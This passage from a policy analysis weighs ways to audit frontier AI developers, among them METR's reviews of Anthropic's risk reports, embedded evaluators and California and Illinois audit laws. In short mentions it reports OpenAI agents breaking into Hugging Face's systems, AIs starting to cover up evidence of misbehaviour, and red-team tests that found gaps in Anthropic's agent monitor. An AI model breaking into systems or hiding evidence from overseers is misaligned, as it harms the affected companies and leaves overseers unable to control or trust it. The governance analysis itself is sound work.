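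Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 363, or 76 percent, and the whole team discussed the rest. They blame much of the disagreement on vague wording. For example, it is hard to decide what counts as "advancing privacy".

OpenAI earned 25 of the 30 points and Apple earned four, while the average company earned a little over half. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief would need to copy it. Eleven companies scored zero on this commitment, and the average was 17 percent. (The paper also gives a figure of 22.9 percent, but this can't be right if eleven companies scored zero and none scored above two-thirds.)

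A company that scored zero on a commitment may still have kept it. As Wang and colleagues acknowledge, a company may protect its weights well without disclosing how, and only one of the eight commitments required public reporting. The scores can also be too generous. Companies that make no audio or image models got full marks for labelling such content. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. The scores are therefore better evidence of what companies disclose than of what they do.

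Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI scored the frameworks themselves, applying 65 weighted criteria to each of the twelve companies. They adapted the criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18 percent, with Anthropic highest at 34 percent and Cohere lowest at 8 percent. A company that matched the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54 percent, so companies could raise their scores substantially without inventing new methods.

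Several of the weaknesses would make an auditor's work difficult:

- Every company scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk it would accept. Many used words such as "severe" without saying how anyone would measure severity.
- Most companies reserved discretion over important steps such as pausing development, with phrases like "may consider" and "as appropriate".
- Several judged their risks relative to those of competitors, so the whole industry could lower its standards together without anyone breaking a promise.
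- Seven of the twelve scored zero on involving internal auditors.
- Some companies had weakened their commitments without clearly explaining why.

This is mainly an adequacy review, and Stelling and colleagues caution that a written commitment may not reflect what a company does. They scored whether a commitment was present, not how good it was, and the scoring involved judgement. Their criteria build on an earlier proposal by one of the co-authors, Siméon Campos, so a company that manages risk well in some other way could lose marks. They acknowledge that low scores may be natural in such a young field.

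Anthropic scored 80 percent in the first study and 34 percent in the second, while Cohere scored 43 and 8 percent. These results are consistent, because a company can publish evidence that it has done many of the things the White House asked for and still have a framework that commits it to little.

### Outside reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic and G42, a technology group based in Abu Dhabi, promised outside reviews of whether they follow their own frameworks. In its 2025 framework, Anthropic planned a review about once a year, limited to whether the company had followed its procedures. Neither company appears to have published the results of a review.

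The public record is better for outside reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, in which the company argues that its models pose little danger. The reviewer has usually been METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. METR assesses whether the evidence supports the company's conclusion. This involves some fact-checking, but it is not a compliance review.

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) was the first in the series and served as a practice run. In it, the company described the risk of its models acting on their own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe as "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic published the report with one review by its own staff and another by METR. METR had seen the unredacted text and a draft of the internal review, received written answers to its questions and interviewed key employees. METR acknowledged at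 the time that its methods would not hold up against a developer trying to game the review.

For the next review, which concerned the model Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic gave METR five passages that it had removed from the public version of its report. It also answered more than two dozen questions, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. Anthropic revised the report after METR reviewed the February 11, 2026 version. METR (2026) then published its reviews of both versions and described how they differed. This practice lets a company correct its mistakes without hiding them from the public.

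The review published in May 2026 was more critical. Anthropic had argued that its models posed very little risk of catastrophe through automating research and development. Part of its evidence was an internal survey about use of the model. METR (2026) objected to the survey's small sample and the framing of its questions, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also thought the argument overlooked the danger of AI greatly speeding up research before fully automating it.

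METR still agreed that the risk was very low, because other evidence had appeared since the model's release. A pass-or-fail verdict would have hidden the most useful finding, that Anthropic had reached a reasonable conclusion from inadequate evidence.

The reviews have varied in depth. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their work as "relatively lightweight". They relied only on the internal version of Anthropic's August 2026 report, and Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact any part of the review. It did neither, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions during the publication process. But reviewers may write more cautiously from the start if they know the company can block publication, and the lack of redactions doesn't rule this out.

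### The November 2026 assessment

METR had far more access for its next two publications. From mid-August to late October 2026, it analysed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed staff about how much AI was speeding up the company's research. This work lasted about 11 weeks, compared with the working week that a Kimberley Process team spends in a country.

METR's main conclusion was that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that scores on standard tests had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

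The second publication, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), compared these findings with the company's own account. METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might have crossed an early warning threshold by then. Of METR's published findings, this is the closest to what a compliance review would examine, because a framework's if-then rules depend on the company recognising when it has crossed a threshold.

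In the public version of its risk report, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by a factor of less than two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less certain. Its central estimate was just below two, and Anthropic thought this more likely too high than too low, but also considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public statement was not necessarily false, but only someone who had read both versions could see how much doubt it left out.

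Most readers cannot check METR's work in the same way. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could share its highest-level conclusions freely and disclose that redactions had affected the supporting evidence. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

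Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its safety framework, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. The second reason is serious, because a review meant to reduce risk should not help everyone speed up. But both reasons apply to much the same passages, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public that month, so outsiders cannot tell how much it would have redacted for safety alone.

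### A reviewer without a fee

METR takes no payment from the companies it reviews, which removes the most obvious financial conflict of interest. It is funded by donations, and in August 2026 it announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. But according to METR's *Featured Research*, companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access to models and free tokens, the units by which developers measure and charge for model use.

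METR therefore still has a reason to be lenient with developers even though no fee is at stake, because much of its work depends on access that each company can refuse. The critical review of May 2026 suggests that this pressure has not stopped METR from criticizing developers, and Anthropic gave it more access afterwards. However, nobody has backchecked the reviews, so it is impossible to know whether METR has missed or softened anything.

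### Working inside several companies

In February and March 2026, METR ran a pilot assessment with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers the risk that AI agents used inside these companies might escape human control. METR tested internal models and read non-public evidence about how the companies supervised them. According to backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, each company received a private report and could decide which of its non-public evidence METR disclosed, but had no editorial control.

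A joint report lets the same reviewer see how four companies handle the same problem, which is an advantage over separate reviews. It may also make it more awkward for a company to refuse when its competitors have agreed. METR stated that the companies had withheld nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise.

METR has also tested safeguards by trying to break them. In early 2026, one of its employees spent three weeks looking for weaknesses in part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. Later that year, a METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent three weeks doing the same at OpenAI. According to METR, the testers found several new vulnerabilities in both exercises. Such tests provide technical evidence, the deepest of the four layers that Homewood and colleagues distinguish.

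METR and Redwood also investigated OpenAI after its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026. Both published reports on August 26. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company discovered on July 20 that its agents were probably responsible, so the outside investigators had at most about five weeks. METR, which took no payment, called its investigation "brief" in the report's title. The investigation covered the agents' reasoning and collaboration as well as their actions, so METR must have had access to detailed records.

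Investigators who arrive after an incident depend on the records that survive. In any audit, managers may have altered or removed some of them, and with AI systems, the AI may have done so too. METR warned in October 2026 that AIs were starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour, and recommended protecting the tools that record what AIs do as critical security infrastructure.

### Government institutes and rival developers

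Government institutes test models without taking money from the developers. OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements with the US AI Safety Institute, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, that allow it to test their models directly. Of the 16 companies Wang and colleagues scored, only these two received a point for sharing information with government. Britain has a similar body, the AI Security Institute.

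The tests can find real faults. In September 2025, OpenAI reported that the US centre had discovered two new security vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks on a computer, and that OpenAI had fixed them within one business day. But testing a model does not establish whether its developer is complying with its commitments. An institute may find that a safeguard is weak without checking whether the company promised a stronger one or carried out its own tests on time.

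A lack of access can also limit the findings. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) report that outside evaluators, including private testers, often get limited access to models, limited information and little time. The European code calls for "appropriate" access but does not specify what that means in practice.

In 2025, rivals OpenAI and Anthropic also ran their own safety tests on each other's released models, with some safeguards relaxed, and published their findings. Anthropic found that two of OpenAI's general-purpose models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, were more willing to help with simulated misuse than OpenAI's reasoning model o3. OpenAI found that Anthropic's models refused up to 70 percent of the questions in one test of factual accuracy, which avoided errors but made the models less useful.

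The arrangement between OpenAI and Anthropic was a small exercise in industry peer review in which the reviewers were also competitors. Each company could gain from embarrassing the other, but each also knew that the other was about to publish findings about it. The two companies reviewed each other, which the accounting profession's peer review programme did not allow firms to do, though publishing both sets of findings gave other researchers a chance to notice any bias. Neither company examined whether the other had kept its promises.

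The table compares the main checks by the five design choices.

| Check | Who selects the reviewers | Who pays | What they see | Who decides | What the public can read |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring public documents | The researchers themselves | No company payment needed | Published documents | The researchers | The scores and the reasons for them |
| METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports | Anthropic | METR's donors; companies provide access and tokens | From one unredacted report to 11 weeks of internal data | METR on its conclusions; Anthropic on redactions | The review without redacted evidence |
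| Government testing | The institute and the developer, by agreement | Taxpayers | Models, sometimes before release | The institute on its findings; the developer on its response | Whatever the two sides publish |
| Hugging Face investigation | OpenAI, by granting access | METR took no payment | Records of the agents' activity | METR and Redwood on their findings | Two outside reports |
| Rival developers' tests | The two developers | Each covers its own work | Released models | Each developer on its own findings | Both sets of findings |

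### The pledges of September 2026

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to improve its models more slowly. As a first step, he committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a developer with about the same access as an employee. He wrote that they should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Days later, OpenAI agreed that assessors should have "editorial independence".

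At the end of the month, six companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that the accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. A company that ignored it would face no legal penalty.

Anthropic's first partner was the consulting firm Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, will test models and their safeguards. Anthropic wrote in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that each company expected to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. It also acknowledged that there were no standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

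The arrangement has an ordinary conflict of interest. As Stanciuc (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, Anthropic pays Accenture and said in the same announcement that pooled or government funding would be better. Accenture is large enough not to depend on a single client, but it also earns money by helping businesses and governments adopt AI, so a damning report about a leading developer could hurt more than one part of its business.

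### Negotiating what evaluators may publish

The promise of editorial independence proved difficult to put into a contract. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that, as late as October 5, both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that evaluators might reveal trade secrets or take them to a competitor. *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, the Indian Express article that carried the story, reports that the two sides discussed having the developer's staff watch evaluators work and barring evaluators from working at two developers at once.

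Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic said that evaluators it had already worked with controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications, although it reserved the right to approve reports by new firms. OpenAI said it did not want approval rights over full reports and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions. Reuters's sources were anonymous and the terms were changing quickly, but Reuters had also seen a contract that can bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent.

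On October 15, Anthropic announced the terms of its arrangement with METR. Six METR employees received office space, company hardware and access to internal systems, roughly what Anthropic's risk assessment teams have. They had no access to customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or the company's practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, but METR may publicly object to them as long as it doesn't reveal what was redacted.

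These terms are clearly better than those for the review that METR published five days later, which it had agreed to earlier and which Anthropic could have vetoed. They do not apply to everyone. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three levels of access:

- At the first level, evaluators carry out narrow investigations and need the company's approval to publish. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August risk report on these terms.
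- At the second, evaluators see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they may challenge in public.
- The third level adds access like an employee's, with similar publication rights. METR was the first to receive it.

A new evaluator thus starts with the least freedom to publish, and Anthropic decides whether to grant it more. Anthropic can reasonably be cautious with people it does not yet know, but the system also gives evaluators a reason to please the company early on, when few outsiders can judge their work.

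Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists independence as one of the requirements for an evaluator. An evaluator should hold no equity in the company and not depend on it financially or operationally. METR meets the financial part of this requirement better than Accenture does. It is less clear whether an organisation that needs access to frontier models can be operationally independent of the companies that build them.

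Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners whom financial regulators place inside large banks, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. The company admits the comparison is imperfect. One important difference is that a bank does not choose its examiners and cannot dismiss them.

Protecting secrets also limits what METR can learn. Anthropic withholds its models' design from the embedded team, partly because evaluators may work for other developers, though it is willing to share some details after internal approval. METR's other researchers, including those who work with Anthropic on different projects, cannot see the team's work. Leaks are a reasonable concern. In 2026, METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its public systems, although it believed they had obtained nothing sensitive.

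The embedded team does not seem to have published any results by early November. McCandlish said that METR's study of the pace of research had begun well before the embedded programme and was separate from it. The study is a useful sign of what the team might achieve with similar access, but it does not test the new terms, which will first be seriously tested when METR wants to publish something that Anthropic would prefer to keep quiet.

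### No full mixed panel so far

No panel with members from government, industry and civil society appears to have reviewed a frontier AI developer. Anthropic has worked with nonprofits, a consulting firm and a government institute, but each had its own agreement and reached its own conclusions. They did not weigh the same evidence together, and there was no shared verdict that any of them could overrule or publicly dissent from.

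The closest international scheme is a reporting framework run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. It supports a code of conduct that the G7 governments adopted in 2023 through the Hiroshima process. The code has 11 commitments on subjects such as risk management and data protection. Companies have not signed it in the way they signed the commitments to the White House.

Since February 2025, companies have been able to report how they apply the code by answering a standard questionnaire, and the OECD publishes their answers. The common format makes companies easier to compare, but the OECD does not audit the answers. The process resembles the self-assessment that new members of the Global Network Initiative complete in their first year, except that no outside assessor follows up and no mixed-stakeholder board votes on the result.

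## What carries over to frontier AI

No mixed-panel review of a frontier AI developer is known, and no compliance review of one has been published, so predictions about either method have to draw on other industries. Six features of frontier AI affect which lessons apply: there are few developers, few people are qualified to review them, their secrets are worth stealing, their models change within weeks, there is no settled standard for what counts as adequate, and the risks fall largely on people outside the companies.

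### Few developers and few reviewers

Twelve companies had published safety frameworks by May 2025. Such a small market makes the payment conflict worse. Suppose an auditor has four equally valuable clients, and one of them has broken a promise and will leave if the auditor reports it. An honest report leaves the auditor with three clients. A false pass keeps all four, but the auditor loses them all if the lie is exposed. The false pass is therefore more profitable on average if the chance of exposure is below one in four. With 20 clients, that chance would have to be below one in 20.

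This favours a mixed panel over an auditor whom the developer chooses and pays, because the panel's members do not depend on the fee for their income. But a small market makes the panel's industry seats hard to fill impartially. Most people with the right experience work for a rival, a partner or an investor of the company under review, and their own employer may be reviewed next. A panel could give those seats to insurers or large business customers, who know less about training models but lose money if a developer's claims are false.

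The shortage of reviewers is a reason to prefer an audit to peer review. If a peer review scheme spreads the few available experts across several panels, each panel may have one member who understands the tests and four who rely on that member. An audit team can keep the experts together. Brundage and colleagues suggest that organisations lacking some of the necessary skills form consortia or hire subcontractors.

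An expert team may be too close to the developers to notice its own bias. METR depends on developers for access, and Accenture depends on Anthropic for fees. The literature also comes from a small circle. *Frontier AI Auditing* has three co-authors from METR and two from Apollo Research, and both organizations could carry out the audits it recommends. Requiring people to wait before moving between developers and auditors would help, but it would also exclude some of the few who can do the work. A panel member from outside the field might miss a technical error but still question a conflict of interest, such as a lead reviewer who used to work for the developer.

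### Secrets and changing models

The need for secrecy also favours an audit over peer review, because an audit can involve fewer people and no competitors. But auditors need vetting too. Homewood and colleagues describe how an insider at Amazon Web Services noticed a misconfiguration during a security compliance review and later exploited it to access data stored by the bank Capital One.

Brundage and colleagues propose showing the most sensitive material to only part of the audit team, on the company's premises and under a strict non-disclosure agreement. They also suggest that AI could summarise information too sensitive to share directly. This would need care, because if a developer used its own model to write the summaries, the auditors would be relying on the developer to vouch for itself.

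If an auditor sees everything but can publish little because of secrecy, the public has to trust the auditor in much the same way it had to trust the developer. This is less of a problem with a panel whose members may publish a dissent, provided they have seen enough to know where they disagree.

Frontier AI changes rapidly, which makes occasional visits by any reviewer less useful. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate finding can become misleading within days or weeks. If a finding holds for six weeks and the auditor comes once a year, it is out of date for the other 46 weeks. They want each finding to state the conditions under which it is valid and to expire when those conditions no longer hold. Auditors would examine slow-moving matters such as governance periodically, review major releases and incidents as they happen, and monitor fast-changing parts of the system automatically.

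A permanent audit team can do this far more easily than a panel of people with other jobs. But factory auditors reported fewer violations when they returned to a factory they had audited before, so the organisation should rotate the people it sends.

Yearly panel visits could still work for matters that change slowly, such as whether staff feel free to delay a launch. Homewood and colleagues warn that employees may censor themselves in front of reviewers, but they also cite research in which employees told auditors about problems they had kept from senior managers.

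### No settled standard, and risks to outsiders

An AI safety framework full of phrases like "may consider" could make audits as ineffective as the chemical industry's certificates, which did not require companies to meet any particular emissions level. An auditor can confirm that the company considered something, but someone else has to decide whether that is enough.

That decision involves values as well as science, which favours a mixed panel. The California Chamber of Commerce objected when the state considered a seven-member commission on AI standards. According to *SB 813* (2026), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the bill, the Chamber argued that no seven people could have the expertise to judge audit methods in fields from healthcare to transport. Established standards bodies bring together thousands of specialists, but they work over many years,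 which would suit AI badly. The Chamber's objection is a good reason not to let a small panel design technical tests, but a weaker reason to keep the panel from deciding how much risk people should have to accept.

Companies also have less reason to control a risk when other people bear most of it, as with routine emissions from chemical plants. An AI developer pays for some of the damage from an unreliable product but could never cover the damage from a pandemic that its model helped someone start. The people at risk therefore have a strong claim to a say.

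Choosing who should represent the people at risk is much harder for frontier AI than for a chemical plant. A review panel can invite one of the plant's neighbours, but the risks of frontier AI may fall on people in every country, and no campaign group has a mandate from all of them. Those people also wouldn't usually notice a skipped safety test. Elected governments have a better claim than campaigners to represent the public, but each represents only its own public and may also want its national developers to win.

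### One claim, checked both ways

Suppose a developer has promised to test every model for dangerous capabilities before using it internally. It claims it finished testing its latest model on 10 March and gave staff access on 12 March. The promise matters even if no customer ever uses the model, because someone could steal it, or it could do damage while working on the company's own systems.

An auditor first has to settle what the terms in a company's claim mean. For example, "using" a model could begin when one engineer tries it or when the whole company has access to it. The auditor then requests the test records, the access logs of the servers that ran the model, and a digital fingerprint of each version. A fingerprint is a short code computed from a file, and it changes if the file does.

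Imagine that the evidence reveals three problems:

- A research group had been using the model to write code since 3 March. Staff call this a pilot.
- The fingerprints differ, because the developer trained the model further after testing it.
- The tests gave the model no tools, whereas staff let it browse the internet and run programs.

The third problem could be the most serious. According to OpenAI guidance described in Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, a model's performance depends on the tools, memory and budget it is given. A model that fails a hacking test without tools may pass it with them. The auditor can check for this problem by repeating some of the tests on the version that staff used, with the same tools.

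The auditor can now report that use began a week before testing ended and that staff received a version nobody had tested. Whether the pilot broke the promise depends on the framework's wording. If the wording is vague, the auditor has to decide, and the client will care a great deal about the decision.

Now suppose a panel of five does the review, with one member from government, two from other companies and two from civil society. They have a week on site. If the company shows them a timeline with the dates 10 and 12 March, they will find the pilot only if somebody knows which logs to request. An engineer from a rival developer would probably know which ones, but would also learn about the company's training schedule.

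The panel is more useful once the facts are known. A civil society member might ask why a pilot should be exempt, since a dangerous model could escape whether it has 20 users or 2,000. The government's representative might know of a threat that the tests didn't cover. But if the panel must be unanimous, an industry member whose company runs untested pilots could keep the word "breach" out of the report.

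A two-stage scheme would use each group for what it does best. The auditor would first establish the dates, versions and tools, and a mixed-stakeholder board would then decide whether the company broke its promise and whether the promise was strong enough. For this case, the board would not need the model's weights or the test questions. But as at the Global Network Initiative, the board would depend on the evidence it received, so a second auditor should recheck some of that evidence.

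### How deep to look and how much to tell

Homewood and colleagues combine their options for a compliance review into three packages.

| | Minimalist | More ambitious | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | Large accounting firm | Accounting firm and a model-testing organisation | Accounting firm and subject experts |
| Evidence | Documents on how the company means to govern itself | Also internal procedures and staff interviews | Also working practices and technical systems |
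| Yardstick | The framework's own wording | A light set of specific controls | A full set of specific controls |
| What the public learns | That a review took place | The overall result | A summary report |
| If the company falls short | No delay to its plans | It delays certain actions until it complies in a few key areas | It delays certain actions until it complies in key areas |
| Timing | When the company chooses | Every 12 months | Every 12 months |

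In the March example, the minimalist review would probably miss all three problems, and the public would hear only that a review had happened, which many people would take as good news. The more ambitious review might discover the pilot through interviews. Only the comprehensive package clearly includes the logs and fingerprints, but an annual review could find the problem months after the damage was done. Homewood and colleagues also list reviews triggered by events, and a new model's first internal use would be a sensible trigger.

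Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how much confidence an audit justifies. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. Level 1 is the best current practice, and they recommend it as a baseline for frontier AI. Level 2, the near-term goal for the most advanced developers, requires auditors to see more non-public information, rely less on the company's word and examine risks across the whole company. At Level 4, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet technically or organisationally feasible.

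In the March example, auditors working at a low level might accept an access log the company had exported itself, but at level 4 they would have to establish that nobody had altered it. The levels are useful because two reports with the same conclusion can rest on very different evidence. However, the levels grade the audit, not the developer, and a company could easily advertise "level 2" as if it were a safety rating.

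### Who employs the reviewers, and who checks them

Giving auditors deeper access does not remove the conflict of interest that arises when companies pay their own auditors. Anthropic proposed in June 2026 that governments pay evaluators or arrange pooled funding instead, according to the Assembly committee's analysis. Because the industry is small, a handful of rich companies could set up a common fund that assigns auditors, as the researchers did in Gujarat.

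A voluntary funding pool would leave some of the conflict of interest in place. If one developer provides 60 percent of the money and can withdraw at any time, the fund's managers have a reason to keep that developer happy, even if individual auditors do not. A compulsory levy would solve this, but the regime would no longer be fully voluntary.

Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors", a non-profit body modelled on the board that inspects US accounting firms. The government would approve the body's standards, and the body could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. This would make dishonest auditors more likely to be caught and increase the penalty for being caught. For example, an auditor with four equally valuable clients would no longer gain from a false pass if the body rechecked more than one audit in four and always detected false passes. But the inspectors would have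 to come from the same small pool of experts as the auditors and would need access to the same secrets.

Governments could instead do some of the auditing themselves. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues) compares nine auditing regimes in areas such as aviation, nuclear cybersecurity, finance and medical software. Public bodies tended to be more involved where risks were severe or uncertain, claims were costly to verify and the information was sensitive. The paper therefore recommends that public bodies take part directly in safety-critical tests, especially those that require access to a model's inner workings. Private auditors under public oversight could review governance and security, and run tests that don't need such access.

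For the March example, this would mean that a private auditor checks the dates and procedures and a government institute repeats the most sensitive tests. The division seems sensible, but the comparison across industries supports it less than the number of cases suggests, because Stein and colleagues described who audits in each industry and did not measure how well the audits worked. They also estimate that a large jurisdiction might need hundreds of staff, and the government would have to compete with developers to hire them.

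The research organisation RAND considered a narrower problem, how to keep frontier models secure from theft and misuse. Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, used seven US compliance regimes and expert interviews to design three models, and added self-regulation as a fourth option:

- **Government-enforced standards.** A new institute would inspect high-risk developers, try to break into their systems and penalise failures. Mitch and colleagues expect this to achieve the most security, at the highest cost to companies.
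- **Authorisation for federal use.** Developers that want to sell to the government would need a third-party security audit. Others could ignore the scheme.
- **Industry-led certification.** A company would assess itself, undergo a third-party audit and then face review by a committee, within an organisation that several stakeholder groups govern.
- **Self-regulation with government help.** Companies would choose their own practices, and the government would share intelligence and expertise.

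The industry-led model is a two-stage scheme if its committee includes members from several groups. RAND rates it medium-low for both security and likely compliance, because companies have little reason to join and the organisation may keep its standards lenient to attract them. Canada's chemical association faced the same pressure to be lenient when members threatened to leave over its demanding reviews. RAND's ratings are informed judgements, not measurements, but the Canadian case supports this one.

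Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025) take a more hopeful view of industry schemes in *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*. They draw four lessons each from aviation and nuclear power, where they think industry consortia were key to improving safety. They argue that similar initiatives could use AI developers' expertise and resources to address emerging risks. The nuclear example applies only partly to AI, because the plants that INPO reviews also answer to a federal regulator. AI developers have no equivalent regulator, and they compete over the methods that a peer reviewer would see.

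### What California kept

California's SB 813 originally went further than any other proposal for private verification. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813* (2025) analyses the March 2025 version, which would have had the Attorney General designate "multistakeholder regulatory organizations" to certify AI models. If a model injured someone while certified, its developer would have had a defence against nearly any claim except one for intentional misconduct.

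These organisations would have been private bodies that had to show independence from the AI industry. Despite their name, they did not have to be mixed panels, and each would have audited its own board, funding and representation of civil society. The bill's sponsor, Fathom, hoped to become one of them. Industry groups complained that companies would have too little influence, while consumer groups objected to the legal protection and to giving public authority to private bodies. In its analysis, the committee warned of a "race to the bottom", in which certifiers would compete for clients by lowering their standards. Bolton and colleagues' model of rating agencies is a good reason to take that warning seriously.

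In April 2025, the bill's author agreed to weaken the legal protection so that certification would only create a presumption that the developer had taken due care, which an injured person could rebut with evidence. By January 2026, the bill had replaced the multistakeholder organisations with a state commission and "independent verification organizations", according to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026).

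The commission in the July 2026 version of SB 813 would have been a mixed-stakeholder panel, but it would have set standards rather than judged companies. The text the governor signed on 9 September, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), has no commission.

| Version | Who verifies | Role of civil society | Effect in court |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Private "multistakeholder" organisations | Each organisation audits its own representation of civil society | Near-complete defence for certified models |
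| July 2026 | Auditors working to a state commission's standards | One of seven seats, with another for workers | An audit is relevant but not conclusive |
| Signed, September 2026 | Expert auditors whom a state agency designates | The agency consults "as appropriate" | An audit is relevant but not conclusive |

The signed law kept the idea that the state should identify trustworthy private verifiers. By 1 January 2028, the Government Operations Agency must write criteria for designating verifiers and procedures for removing them. The agency must also convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. Civil society groups may take part, but the law does not guarantee them a place. The law does not require developers to hire a verifier.

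The law also leaves most of the conflict of interest over payment in place. A company may pay its verifier market rates as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. This forbids a bonus for a good report, but a verifier can still hope that a good report will bring the client back next year.

Verifiers must report every year on their methods, and on changes to their governance and funding that bear on their independence. They must explain any redactions and keep the redacted text for five years. But they do not have to disclose in these reports what they found at any company. The office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, calls the framework flexible and voluntary. BSA, a software industry group, argued that it was premature because California had not yet decided which uses of AI require an audit.

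A companion law, AB 1405, regulates the auditors. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the state must open a public register by 1 January 2029, and from that date only registered auditors may conduct the audits the law covers. Anyone can report an auditor's misconduct, and the agency can remove the auditor from the register. In 2025, the agency estimated that running an earlier version of the bill would cost $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025).

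An earlier version of the rules barred auditors from working for a client for 12 months after an audit. The signed version is weaker, and bars them from seeking or accepting such a job only while they are taking part in the audit. It also has a broader ban on audits by anyone whose financial, business or other relationships could reasonably be expected to impair their independence. Depending on how the agency interprets this, free access to a developer's models might count as such a relationship.

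These laws could affect reviews of safety frameworks, even though SB 813 is voluntary. A separate California law requires large frontier developers to comply with the frameworks they publish, and SB 813 defines a covered audit as an audit of the controls a company needs to comply with state law. A review of whether a developer followed its framework would probably qualify as a covered audit. From 2029, an outside reviewer might have to register even if, like METR, it charges nothing.

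### Compulsory audits in Illinois and beyond

An early version of that California law would have made large developers hire an auditor every year to check compliance with their own safety protocols, but the legislature removed the requirement. Illinois lawmakers went further in 2026 with SB 315. According to the Assembly committee's analysis, the bill requires large frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to follow a published framework and have a third party audit their compliance every year. When the committee wrote its analysis for a hearing on 1 July, the governor had signalled that he would sign the bill. OpenAI and Anthropic supported it.

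Auditors under the Illinois bill can see all the material they reasonably need. They report on whether the developer has substantially complied, any material deviations, the developer's internal controls and their own conflicts of interest. The state's Attorney General and emergency management agency can read the reports, and the public gets a high-level summary. Unlike in a voluntary audit, the developer can't refuse to be audited or keep a bad result from the authorities. The developer still hires the auditor, though. In the March example, an Illinois auditor could demand the logs, but the developer would decide whether to renew the auditor's contract the next year.

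The Great American AI Act, a bipartisan draft federal law released in June 2026, would strengthen the auditor's position further. The US government would license verifiers, who would assess twice a year whether each large developer complies with the law and whether its framework is adequate. The government could suspend a verifier or refer problems to the Attorney General. Licensing would keep out unqualified auditors, but a developer could still look for the most lenient licensed one.

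Fathom compares this federal draft with the proposals that Anthropic and OpenAI published at about the same time. It considers OpenAI's the weakest, partly because developers would hire their own auditors, who would not need a government licence. Anthropic's proposal would let the government block a dangerous model, the federal draft would let attorneys general ask a court to block one, and OpenAI's would give the government only an advisory role. Fathom's enthusiasm for the federal draft is unsurprising because it has spent two years promoting its own version of private verification, but the differences it identifies are real. It also reports smaller steps in other states. Virginia ordered a study of the idea in April 2026, and Connecticut authorised a voluntary pilot in May.

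The EU has relied on a code of practice for general-purpose AI. Homewood and colleagues noted in 2025 that its third draft recommended that companies assess whether they will adhere to their own frameworks, which a company can do without outsiders. The code doesn't define "appropriate" access for outside testers, so if an evaluator needs server logs to check a claim like the one about 10 March, the company could decide that appropriate access doesn't include them.

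### Should civil society have a seat?

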